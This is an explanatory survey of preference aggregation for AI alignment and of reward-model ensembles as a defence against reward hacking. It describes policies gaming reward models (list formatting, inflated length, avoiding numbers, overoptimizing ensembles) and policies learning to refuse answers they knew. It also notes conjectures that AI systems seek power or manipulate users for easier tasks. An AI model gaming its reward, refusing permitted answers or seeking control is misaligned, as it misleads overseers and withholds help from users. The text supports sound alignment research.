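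### From one person to many

John Harsanyi extended the case for a single scale from individuals to groups. His theorem has four premises:

- Each person's preferences satisfy the four axioms.
- The ranking used for society satisfies them too.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, society ranks X above Y.
- Everyone assigns the same probabilities to events.

It follows that society's utility function is a weighted sum of individual ones:

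U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The weights w are the same for every outcome x. Many people who would never call themselves utilitarians find the premises reasonable, and AI researchers cite the theorem as a reason to train systems on combined preferences.

The theorem does not specify the weights. With equal weights, the ten judges' scores total 12 for A, 0 for C and −12 for B. If the two who like detail care five times as much as the others, A's total falls to 16 − 20 = −4 and B's rises to 4. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that an impartial person would imagine having an equal chance of being anyone. But each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit, so equal weights mean nothing until someone decides how to compare one person's strength of preference with another's.

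Pluralists can reject any of the premises. Those who believe in incomparable values deny that every individual has complete preferences, and they see even less reason for society to have them. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying the independence axiom to society. If two patients need the same kidney and would benefit equally, then with equal weights, giving it to the first patient is as good as tossing a coin, yet most people think the coin toss is fairer. The unanimity premise depends on shared beliefs, since two duellists may both want to fight because each is sure of winning.

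Harsanyi's theorem may not fit the annotation data either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it applies most naturally to people's preferences about their own welfare, whereas annotators usually judge how well an answer meets written instructions. A weighted sum of such judgments might be a useful measure of quality, but the theorem does not justify treating it as a measure of society's good.

Arrow's theorem covers the case where people's rankings are known but not how strongly they feel. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting three conditions. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group must rank X above Y. No one person should always get their way. And the group's ranking of X and Y must depend only on how people rank X and Y, a condition called independence of irrelevant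 alternatives. (Some writers use this name for von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, a different condition.)

Majority voting can fail to combine incompatible rankings into a single ranking. Suppose one voter ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and a third ranks C above A above B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

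Arrow's theorem doesn't show that every group faces this problem. Majority voting gives the ten judges a clear ranking of A, C, B. The theorem also doesn't apply if we can compare how much different people care, because the rule can then add up their utilities. It also assumes that the group needs a complete ranking. Sen's device drops that assumption and satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions, but it gives every person a veto. Researchers who have only rankings must therefore give up something, and the theorem doesn't determine what.

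### From impossible objectives to uncertain ones

Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that AI systems may be able to avoid Arrow's problem but will still face a harder one. In population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, several attractive principles contradict each other even if everyone accepts all of them. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved many results of this kind. The following worlds illustrate a simple example, with invented numbers for how well people's lives go.

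| World | People |
|---|---|
| 1 | A thousand people with excellent lives, at level 100 |
| 2 | The same thousand at level 101, plus a vast number of others at level 1 |
| 3 | As many people as in World 2, all at level 2 |
| 4 | As many people as in World 2, all at level 3 |

World 2 seems at least as good as World 1, because the original people are better off and the new ones have lives worth living. World 3 seems at least as good as World 2 if the added population is large enough, because it removes a great inequality and most people gain. World 4 is better than World 3, because everyone is better off. Together, these judgments imply that World 4 is better than World 1. Yet many people believe a world of excellent lives is at least as good as a world with any number of lives barely worth living, which implies that World 1 is at least as good as World 4.

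A system with a complete and transitive ranking has to violate at least one of these four judgments. Eckersley argues that learning the ranking from human feedback doesn't help, because the people giving the feedback have the same conflicting intuitions. He proposes making the objective uncertain and calculates how much uncertainty is needed.

One way is to use a partial order, which leaves some pairs of worlds undecided. At least two of the four judgments must be left undecided, and the same minimum holds for a cycle of any length. If only the comparison between World 1 and World 4 were left undecided, the other three judgments would still imply, by transitivity, that World 4 is better. The same reasoning applies to any other single judgment.

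The other way is to assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Each complete ranking violates at least one judgment in the cycle, so the probabilities of violating the individual judgments add up to at least 1. In a cycle of n judgments, at least one therefore has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated, which is 25% for the four worlds.

Probabilities alone don't determine what the system should do. Suppose it gives a 25% chance to each of the four rankings that violate just one judgment. Each judgment is then 75% likely to be correct. If the system always takes the more likely side of a pair, it prefers World 2 to World 1, World 3 to World 2, World 4 to World 3, and World 1 to World 4. These preferences form the same circle that majority voting produced. Eckersley suggests that the system choose the option most likely to be best, but ask a person when that option's lead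 over the runner-up is too small. Here each world has a 25% chance of being best, so the system would ask.

These theorems apply only to someone who wants to keep all four judgments. Some philosophers reject the last and accept that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than World 1. They face no contradiction and have no need for uncertainty. Eckersley replies that building any such answer into high-stakes systems would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about it. That is a good reason for caution, but it comes from human disagreement rather than the mathematics.

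Eckersley also conjectures that powerful AI systems with objectives that are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, and that systems with uncertain objectives will do so only if others threaten a wide range of objectives. The second conjecture is doubtful, because a system that is unsure of its goals may still seek resources and control, which are useful for almost any objective.

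### Can one reward express every goal?

Reinforcement learning researchers have their own version of this dispute. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes a different claim, that maximizing reward in a rich enough environment can produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that minimizes hunger, for example, must learn to recognize nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals. The paper adds that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

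Silver and colleagues' claim is about abilities and gives little support to the idea that one number can represent what people value. They expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities. For example, they say a system rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to persuade people to help it and to invent new technology. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, compare this example to the thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips consumes all the world's resources.

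Vamplew and colleagues prefer a vector reward, with a separate number for each objective, and point out that weighted sums can never select certain compromises. Suppose we lower the score of compromise C from 0 to −0.5 for all ten judges. A still scores +2 with one group and −2 with the other, and B the reverse. Either A or B then has a weighted average of at least 0 whatever weights we give the groups, so C never wins. A rule that protects the worst-off group would choose C, because −0.5 is better than −2.

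A defender of weighted sums can reply that a coin toss between A and B gives each group an average of 0, which both should prefer to −0.5. This is a good reply if only averages matter, but it is less convincing to someone who thinks the losing group still gets a bad answer. The example also counts only against weighted sums, not against scalars in general, because the lowest score any group gives is itself a single number.

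Their other objection is that no scalar can represent absolute priority, such as always putting safety before helpfulness. A scalar can do this if there are finitely many outcomes and no gambles, because the outcomes can be numbered in the right order. But once risk is involved, maximizing a scalar that gives any weight to helpfulness means accepting some tiny risk of harm for a large enough gain in helpfulness. This is the conflict with continuity in the table of axioms.

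Vector rewards have a practical advantage too. A self-driving car has to balance travel time, energy use and the risk of injury, and Vamplew and colleagues argue that its engineers aren't the right people to set that balance. Somebody must choose a balance before the car moves, but if the car has learned about each objective separately, others can inspect that choice and change it later without starting again.

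Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when the reward hypothesis, as they interpret it, is true. A goal can be expressed as a reward that depends only on the latest experience if and only if it satisfies the four axioms and an additional one. Under the additional axiom, an event that comes before two possible futures may reduce the difference in value between them, but only by a factor that depends on the event itself. The goal "do the opposite of what you did last time" violates this axiom, because the earlier action determines which later action is better. Developers can often solve this problem by making the reward depend on the earlier action as well. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives efficient methods for checking whether a reward that depends only on the latest experience can express a particular task.

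Goals with a fixed limit can violate independence. Suppose a taxi should be as fast as possible while using at most 10 units of energy on average. The fast route uses 16 units and the slow route 8, so the slow route is better because only it meets the limit. If there is a 50% chance that the taxi stays in the garage and uses nothing, the averages fall to 8 and 4. Both routes then meet the limit, so the fast one is better. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues conclude that such goals fall outside the hypothesis, but a critic could equally conclude that the axioms exclude a sensible goal.

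In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude from the result that researchers can keep using scalar rewards but should know which goals a scalar excludes, including any that treat two values as incomparable. Completeness, the requirement that any two options can be compared, matters most for a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt. Scores can always reproduce a complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of answers, but they can't reproduce a refusal to rank two answers, because two scores are either equal or one is higher.

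### Would rational people agree in the end?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to be able to leave some options unranked. In their account, people evaluate options by different standards, such as honesty and kindness, then weigh these standards against each other where they can, and then decide. An AI assistant that respects this process would recognize when a choice is hard and help the user think it through without steering them toward an answer. For example, a system that ranks every option might push people toward one kind of career before they had formed any preference of their own.

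They also see a possible safety benefit. A system that compares rewards across all its tasks has a reason to manipulate users into giving it easier ones, and treating different tasks as incomparable removes that reason. But they acknowledge that it is unclear how to build incomplete preferences into AI systems at scale. A complete list of which options a person can and can't compare would be enormous and would give little guidance in new situations.

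If people would eventually agree on what is good, their rankings would only need to be kept apart temporarily, as is often the case in science. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, argue that much work on AI alignment assumes an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", which holds that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would settle on one ethics. An example of such work is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to guide AI by what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Leibo and colleagues consider the axiom optional and doubtful, citing evidence that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. They propose that each AI system follow the norms of the community it serves, with several overlapping authorities to manage conflicts.

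The evidence shows that agreement isn't coming soon, which is enough for most practical purposes. It can't show what people would think under ideal conditions, because nobody has experienced them. Leibo and colleagues go further than most pluralists by rejecting a sharp line between fact and opinion. They still distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values, and anyone deciding what to do with conflicting judgments needs at least that distinction.

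The claim that people will keep disagreeing about values is separate from the claim that some values are incomparable. Everyone might come to agree that liberty and equality are incomparable, and monists, who believe there is only one basic value, might never agree on which it is. Lasting disagreement, with no known neutral way to weigh people's rankings against each other, is therefore enough reason for developers to keep those rankings separate, even if they don't accept value pluralism. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) accordingly treats alignment as a matter of governance, in which institutions have to decide whose interests count and give the people affected a way to contest the decision.

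## Ensembles of reward models and their effect on reward hacking

An ensemble of reward models that predict the same judgments uses disagreement between them as a sign of error. A policy that exploits a flaw in one model may gain little if the others don't share it. How well this protects against reward hacking depends on whether the models make different mistakes and how the developer combines their scores.

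### Building an ensemble

The members of the ensembles that take the least compute to train differ only in the random seed of their fine-tuning, the short final training on comparisons. Coste and colleagues trained five copies of one pretrained model this way, with the same data and settings. The seed determined the order of the comparisons and the starting values of the last layer, which produces the score. Giving each copy a different part of the data might have made them more varied, but reward models trained on less data performed worse.

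Ensemble members can also share most of one network, each with its own last layer or its own adapter (a small set of extra weights). *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which adapters protected against reward hacking better than separate last layers did.

Varying the pretraining, the long initial training on general text, takes far more compute than varying only the fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each version five times for each task. The pretraining seed changed the starting weights and the sample of text used to train the model.

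They then tested how much overrating the extra variety revealed. Each of the largest reward models picked the summary it rated highest out of 64, and the other models scored that summary. The chosen summaries averaged 2.88 from the model that picked them, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. Scores from models with the same pretraining thus revealed less than half as much overrating as scores from the others.

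A developer can also combine reward models from different companies. However, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that different seeds or models may still produce the same errors on the answers that optimization finds.

Before combining scores, the developer has to give the models a common zero, because the Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the differences between a model's scores. Suppose one model gives answers X and Y scores of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 3. If the ensemble uses the lowest score for each answer, X and Y tie at 0. If we add 10 to both of the second model's scores, both of the lowest scores come from the first model and X wins. If we add 10 to the first model's scores instead, both come from the second model and Y wins. The winner therefore depends on where each model's zero happens to be, which is arbitrary.

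Shifting a reward model's zero can also change which answer has the higher variance or median, but not which has the higher mean, because it changes the mean of every answer to the prompt by the same amount. Eisenstein and colleagues add a training term that gives the models roughly the same zero. Reward models that learn from ratings of single answers, such as whether a summary is factual, don't need this correction.

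### Rules for combining the scores

Suppose an ensemble has k members, and member i gives answer y to prompt x the score rᵢ(x, y). Coste and colleagues compared three ways of turning the k scores into one reward:

- **Mean rule:** R(x, y) = (1/k) × Σ rᵢ(x, y)
- **Worst-case rule:** R(x, y) = the lowest of r₁(x, y), …, rₖ(x, y)
- **Variance-penalty rule:** R(x, y) = m − λ × (1/k) × Σ (rᵢ(x, y) − m)², where m is the mean score and λ sets the price of disagreement

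The rules can rank the same answers differently. If the ten judges from the earlier example are reward models, eight score answer A at +2 and two score it at −2, while all ten score answer C at 0. The variance of A's scores is 2.56.

| Rule | Reward for A | Reward for C | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | 0 | A |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.94 | 0 | A |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | −0.08 | 0 | C |
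| Worst case | −2 | 0 | C |

The mean rule still lets a policy exploit one faulty member. If one model in five overrates an answer by 10 points, the reward rises by 2. Under the worst-case rule, the overrating has no effect as long as another member scores the answer accurately, but a single member that underrates a good answer lowers its reward. The variance penalty falls between the two. Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are limits or approximations of a single formula.

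### Two early experiments

Coste and colleagues were the first to study ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in language models. They followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and most of the reported ensembles had five reward models with 44 million each. They ran everything twice, once with the gold model's labels unchanged and once with 25% of them flipped.

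The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Ensembles raised the final gold score over that of the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and variance-penalty rules showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean rule led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty, with β = 0.01, stopped it with almost no loss in performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably limited the policy's improvement.

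Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between ensemble members during training. With clean labels, the variance almost tripled under the mean rule but grew only slightly under the variance penalty. With noisy labels, the variance started much higher, then grew about 2.5-fold under the mean rule and by about 20% under the penalty. The policy trained on the mean was therefore moving toward answers the members disagreed about, as one would expect if it were exploiting the errors of individual members. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, so adding more members would probably have helped little.

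Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion a few months later. They trained their reward models on human comparisons of dialogue and of summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), and on a third task that rewarded factual summaries. Their evaluators were a larger T5 reward model and PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not been trained on the comparisons.

Ensembles did better than single reward models here too. When the largest reward models chose among 64 summaries, the T5 evaluator preferred the chosen summary to one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for the mean of five models with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% for the mean of five with different pretraining. How the five scores were combined mattered less than the pretraining. With different pretraining, the win rate was 88.3% for the lowest score, 88.9%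 for the median and 89.5% for the mean minus one standard deviation.

The differences were larger with reinforcement learning. The table shows the T5 evaluator's average scores for dialogue policies trained with the smallest reward models. The ensembles used the mean rule.

| KL penalty (β) | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
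| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a single reward model, true quality fell after little optimization. The ensemble whose members had different pretraining worked with a smaller penalty and reached a higher peak, but quality eventually fell there too. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean didn't prevent this, and at β = 0.025 it lowered the score from 1.22 to 0.64. With larger reward models, ensembles with different pretraining showed no such decline when T5 was the evaluator. But T5 was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, and evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more reward hacking.

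Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for specific hacks in the policies' answers. In the human comparisons, about 8% of both preferred and rejected dialogue answers were formatted as lists. After training with an ensemble, the policy formatted about half of its answers that way. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. The ensembles failed to prevent these hacks because their members made the same mistakes.

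### Why the two experiments differ

The contrast is partly due to the different measurements. A 75% gain in gold score and a rise in win rate from 85.3% to 90% are on different scales, so the first isn't necessarily a larger effect. Coste and colleagues also optimized much harder in best-of-n, choosing from 12,500 answers instead of 64, which created far more opportunities to select an answer that a single reward model had scored too highly.

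The labels probably matter more. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the errors had no pattern that all the reward models could learn. The errors could affect each model differently, and combining the scores would then remove much of the damage. This fits their finding that ensembles helped more with noisy labels than with clean ones. In Eisenstein and colleagues' data, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and all the reward models could learn that preference and then exaggerate it.

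A gold model can also hide reward hacking. If it favors long answers as much as the smaller reward models do, the experiment counts extra length as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by counting lists and measuring length directly. Their results are therefore the better guide to hacks that exploit human habits, while Coste and colleagues' results show how well ensembles handle errors that differ from one model to another.

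The two studies also differ on the mean rule, which overoptimized in one and performed at or near the top in the other. The size of the reward models may explain this. When Eisenstein and colleagues used their smallest reward models to choose summaries, the cautious rules did slightly better than the mean, with a win rate of 73.1% for the mean minus one standard deviation against 72.1% for the mean. Coste and colleagues' 44-million-parameter models were a fifth the size of those. Small models probably make more errors of their own, so a penalty on disagreement has more to correct.

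### Newer models and panels of judges

Later tests with larger models support the more cautious conclusion. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a gold model with 8 billion parameters, reward models with up to 2.7 billion, and a policy with 7 billion. Policies trained on four-member ensembles with the worst-case and variance-penalty rules still overoptimized the reward.

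They attribute this to the policy drifting toward text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, which all members may overrate. They tested this by checking whether each token (a word or part of a word) in the policy's answers was plausible given that data. A reward model agreed with the gold model about which of two answers was better 76% of the time when every token was plausible, and 58% of the time when some weren't.

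Dai and colleagues therefore trained a single reward model that also predicts the next token in its own training data. During reinforcement learning, they gave the lowest possible value to any token that was implausible under this model. The gold score then kept rising with all three sizes of reward model, and ended higher than with either ensemble. So far this advantage has been shown only in the gold-model setting, which cannot reveal hacks that the gold model also rewards. Dai and colleagues call for more tests with human preferences.

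Reward models from different companies have different weaknesses. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested eight open reward models on 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one good answer and one that imitated it but contained a deliberate flaw. Depending on the model, the good answer was preferred in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. On one type of flaw involving fake or unsupported authority, the weakest model was right 34% of the time and the strongest 98%, so a mixed ensemble could help if it gave enough weight to the stronger models. But on one type of broken legal reasoning, no model was right more than 79% of the time, and most were right less than 65%.

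These averages don't show whether every model misjudged the same pairs, which is what matters for an ensemble. A developer who already knows about a flaw may not need an ensemble. Liu and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal representation that separated flawed answers from good ones, then removed it from the last layer. This raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of 21 percentage points without further training. But the method needs examples of each flaw, while disagreement between reward models can in principle expose a flaw that nobody has thought of.

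Many developers now use general-purpose language models as judges, and a panel of judges is another kind of ensemble. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 otherwise, while "I don't know" earned half a point. Lenient judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policies never learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter.

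The strict judges then rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic. Abstaining therefore earned more reward than answering, and the policies learned to abstain on the whole category. With individual judges, one policy refused to name 89–98% of the former capitals it had known before training, and the other refused 53–82%. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent this, with refusal rates of 85% and 95%.

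The panel failed because its judges, though from different laboratories, tended to reject the same correct answers. When one of the four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. If each judge had kept its own threshold, the worst-case rule would have been stricter than the vote, because a single rejection would have been enough. Guarding against overrated answers can thus make a policy avoid answers that the judges underrate.

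Yue and Vance got better results from disagreement within a single model. Before training, they asked the policy each question 32 times. They then rewarded it for giving its most common answer or, where its answers had varied too much, for abstaining. This training used no judge and no correct answers, yet the resulting policies scored on average within 0.2 points out of 100 of those trained with an answer key. They refused only about a tenth of the questions about former capitals whose answers they had known. The comparison covers only short factual questions, where a model's consistency is a good guide to whether it is right.

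### Folding the members into one model

The mean rule ignores how far apart the scores are. An answer that gets +2 from eight models and −2 from two earns the same reward as one that gets +1.2 from all ten. Yet in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, the mean did about as well as the rules that penalize disagreement, which means that much of the ensemble's benefit must come from averaging.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason. Each member's score can be treated as the true reward plus an error that all members share and an error of its own. Averaging k members leaves the shared error unchanged. If the individual errors are independent, averaging divides their typical size by √k, so five members reduce it to about 45% of the original.

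Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the optimal policy for its mean reward performs more and more like the optimal policy for the average of all the reward models that the training process could produce. The expected difference in performance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the number of models in the ensemble. If that average equals the true reward, a large enough ensemble yields a policy that performs arbitrarily close to the best possible one. But if all the models overrate long answers, the policy will exploit that error regardless of the ensemble's size. The proof assumes that the developer draws the models independently from the same training process, and the paper doesn't test ensembles experimentally.

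If most of an ensemble's benefit comes from averaging, a developer may not need to keep the separate members. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model, then averaged their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to get a single reward model. Averaging the weights would be the same as averaging the scores if a score were a linear function of the weights. It isn't in a neural network, and averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that doesn't work. But models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay close enough that the averaged model is at least as accurate as its members are on average.

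Ramé and colleagues made the members differ by varying the order of the data, the learning rate and other settings, and by starting each member from a different point in an earlier stage of fine-tuning. On summaries, a policy trained with the averaged model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. Increasing the number of members from two to six to ten raised peak quality and delayed its eventual decline.

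Ramé and colleagues also found that averaging weights was more robust to wrong labels than averaging scores. In their account, each model memorizes wrong labels in a different way, so averaging the weights cancels much of the memorization and keeps what the models have in common. This helps when the labels are mistakes. But they also list differences of opinion, along with fatigue and misunderstanding, as causes of inconsistent labels, so a reward model that discards unusual labels may also discard a minority's preferences.

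Weight averaging also limits variety, because it works only for models with the same pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues got their best results from models with different pretraining, and a developer who wants that kind of ensemble has to run every member on every answer.

Fu and Xue start from one model instead of several. They copy some of its internal layers eight times to make "experts". One shared expert processes every input, while a small routing network chooses which of the other seven to use for each token. They train the model on human comparisons, then merge the eight experts into one, giving the shared expert 75% of the weight and dividing the rest among the others. The merged model scores answers as fast as an ordinary reward model, whereas a four-member ensemble takes about four times as long.

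The comparison between policies trained with this merged model and those trained with four-member ensembles used GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. The results below are for the best version of the merged model, which used six of the seven optional experts for each token during training.

| Opponent | Merged model wins | Tie | Merged model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rule | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Variance-penalty rule | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |
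| Worst-case rule | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |

The mean rule performed best against the method, although it is the only one of the three rules that ignores disagreement. A version trained with four optional experts lost to it, 11.8% to 17.1%. These differences are small, and the reward models were weak. Even the best merged model picked the answer people had preferred only 58–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

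Merging may also lose something useful. With six optional experts, the gold score reached a higher peak with the merged model but then declined, while with the unmerged version it kept improving for most of training. This suggests that keeping the experts' specialized knowledge was useful. But the unmerged version also outputs a single score and doesn't penalize disagreement between experts, so its steadier improvement doesn't show that the policy needed a signal when they disagreed.

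The success of these methods weakens the claim that developers must preserve disagreement to reduce reward hacking. The members have to differ during training, because averaging identical models has no effect, but a developer can often merge them afterward and keep much of the protection. The strongest evidence for keeping the scores separate is Coste and colleagues' experiment with noisy labels, where optimizing the mean score led to overoptimization and using the two rules that account for the spread of scores did not. However, that experiment used very small reward models, and Dai and colleagues found overoptimization under the same two rules with larger ones.

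Separate scores can still help developers detect reward hacking even if the policy trains on their mean. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the variance between scores more than doubled, which a developer could not have seen with a merged model. Checking a sample of answers at intervals would take much less compute than running every member throughout training. It is less clear whether the spread helps developers choose which answers to send to people for more labels. In a 2022 experiment cited in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that choosing examples by an ensemble's uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random. Eisenstein and colleagues note that Gleave and Irving suspected the members were too alike because they all came from the same pretrained model.

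## Errors that all reward models share

Disagreement within an ensemble can flag a mistake only if some members avoid it. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether ensemble members disagree most where the ensemble is most wrong. They trained one reward model on about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Larger ensembles and larger models did only modestly better. The members probably shared much of their error.

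### The shared part of an error

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab explain this with the same breakdown that shows why averaging helps. Each judge's score is the sum of the answer's true quality, an error the judges share, and an error specific to that judge. A judge here is any model that scores answers, whether a reward model or a general-purpose language model.

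Suppose an answer has a true quality of 0, and five judges have individual errors of +1, +0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. The mean score is 0, which is correct. If all five also overrate the answer by 2 because it is long, their scores become 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1. The mean is now 2 points too high, but the variance is unchanged. The worst-case and variance-penalty rules don't fix this, because the lowest score also rises by 2 and the variance penalty subtracts the same amount as before.

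A shared error is harmless if it raises the score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount, because the ranking stays the same. The dangerous shared errors favour some answers over others.

Let σ² be the variance of one judge's error across answers, and let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. If J judges have the same error variance, the error of their mean score has the variance

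Var(mean error) = σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

With five judges, ρ = 0.6 and σ² = 1, the variance of the judges' mean is 0.2 + 0.48 = 0.68. If the judges were independent, it would be 0.2. The effective number of judges, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), is the number of independent judges whose mean would be equally reliable. Here it is 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

Adding more judges hardly helps. Ten judges reduce the variance to 0.64 and a hundred to about 0.60, but no number can reduce it below 0.6, because averaging doesn't reduce the error the judges share. In the simple split above, ρ is the fraction of each judge's error variance that comes from this shared error.

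If the judges' scores have a common zero, the expected disagreement between them is σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. The table shows both quantities for five judges with σ² = 1.

| Correlation (ρ) | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The two variances always add up to σ². If judges become more alike without becoming more accurate, their disagreement falls by exactly as much as the variance of their mean's error rises. A developer who watches only the disagreement would mistake this for an improvement. Disagreement also falls when every judge becomes more accurate, so a low value doesn't show whether the judges are accurate or just alike.

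### Why the scores cannot reveal it

Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the judges' scores can distinguish a real difference in quality from a bias that all the judges share. Suppose five judges all score long answers 2 points higher than short ones. Long answers may really be 2 points better, or length may make no difference and all five judges may overrate long answers by 2 points. The scores would be the same either way.

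The same argument works for any shared error. If all the judges overrate an answer by the same amount, a developer could count that amount as part of the answer's true quality instead of as error. Each score is the sum of true quality and error, so no score would change, and neither would the mean, the variance, the correlations between judges or anything else computed from the scores. To tell shared error from true quality, the developer therefore needs either a check from outside the ensemble or an assumption about what shared errors look like. Levins accepted that agreement among scientific models similarly can't confirm the assumptions they share.

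*CARE* (2026) assumes that the scores that 11 to 20 language models give as judges result from true quality and from hidden influences that affect several judges at once. It then looks for links between those influences and visible features such as length and style. On its test data, the combined scores were more accurate than simple averages or majority votes. But the method depends on the assumed structure, which can't be confirmed from the scores alone.

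### What happens under optimization

A shared error may affect only a few unusual answers, but those are the answers that optimization favours. In best-of-n, let K be the number of answers the policy draws, and let v be the variance of the mean score's error. Leaving aside errors that affect every answer to the prompt equally, Afrin and Shihab show that the expected overrating of the chosen answer is at most

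√(2v × log K)

On average, the chosen answer's true quality is at most twice this amount below that of the best of the K answers. The table gives the limit on overrating for σ² = 1.

| Judges | 16 answers | 256 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five, ρ = 0 | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| Five, ρ = 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.75 |
| Unlimited number, ρ = 0.6 | 1.82 | 2.58 |

The limit grows slowly because very large errors are rare, so drawing 16 times as many answers raises it by only 41%. But at ρ = 0.6, even an unlimited number of judges lowers the limit by just 6%.

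The bound assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. Measuring the variance doesn't establish this, since a judge might be accurate on nearly every answer and very wrong about a few. The actual overrating can also be well below the bound. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normally distributed errors, it never exceeded 56% of the bound.

The policy may also choose new answers in response to earlier scores. The bound then holds only if the errors still meet its assumptions conditional on all earlier answers and scores. Reinforcement learning can break this condition by moving the policy toward answers that the judges score inaccurately, so the bound suits best-of-n better than policy training.

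Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that under a KL penalty with weight β, the harm from a reward error can grow exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. Adding judges that make the same error doesn't reduce this harm.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports this kind of failure in training. A language model learned to solve problems using rewards from an ensemble of evaluator models. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, as had also happened with a single evaluator. The model had apparently found strategies that earned high rewards from all the evaluators.

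### A test with known answers

Afrin and Shihab also used GSM8K to test ensembles, because its answer key shows which answers are right. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five reward models scored them. The researchers tried every combination of the five and compared six ways of choosing an answer. With all five reward models, the results on the 120 test problems were as follows.

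| Rule for choosing | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Mean score | 12 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Mean weighted by the judges' error correlations | 13 |

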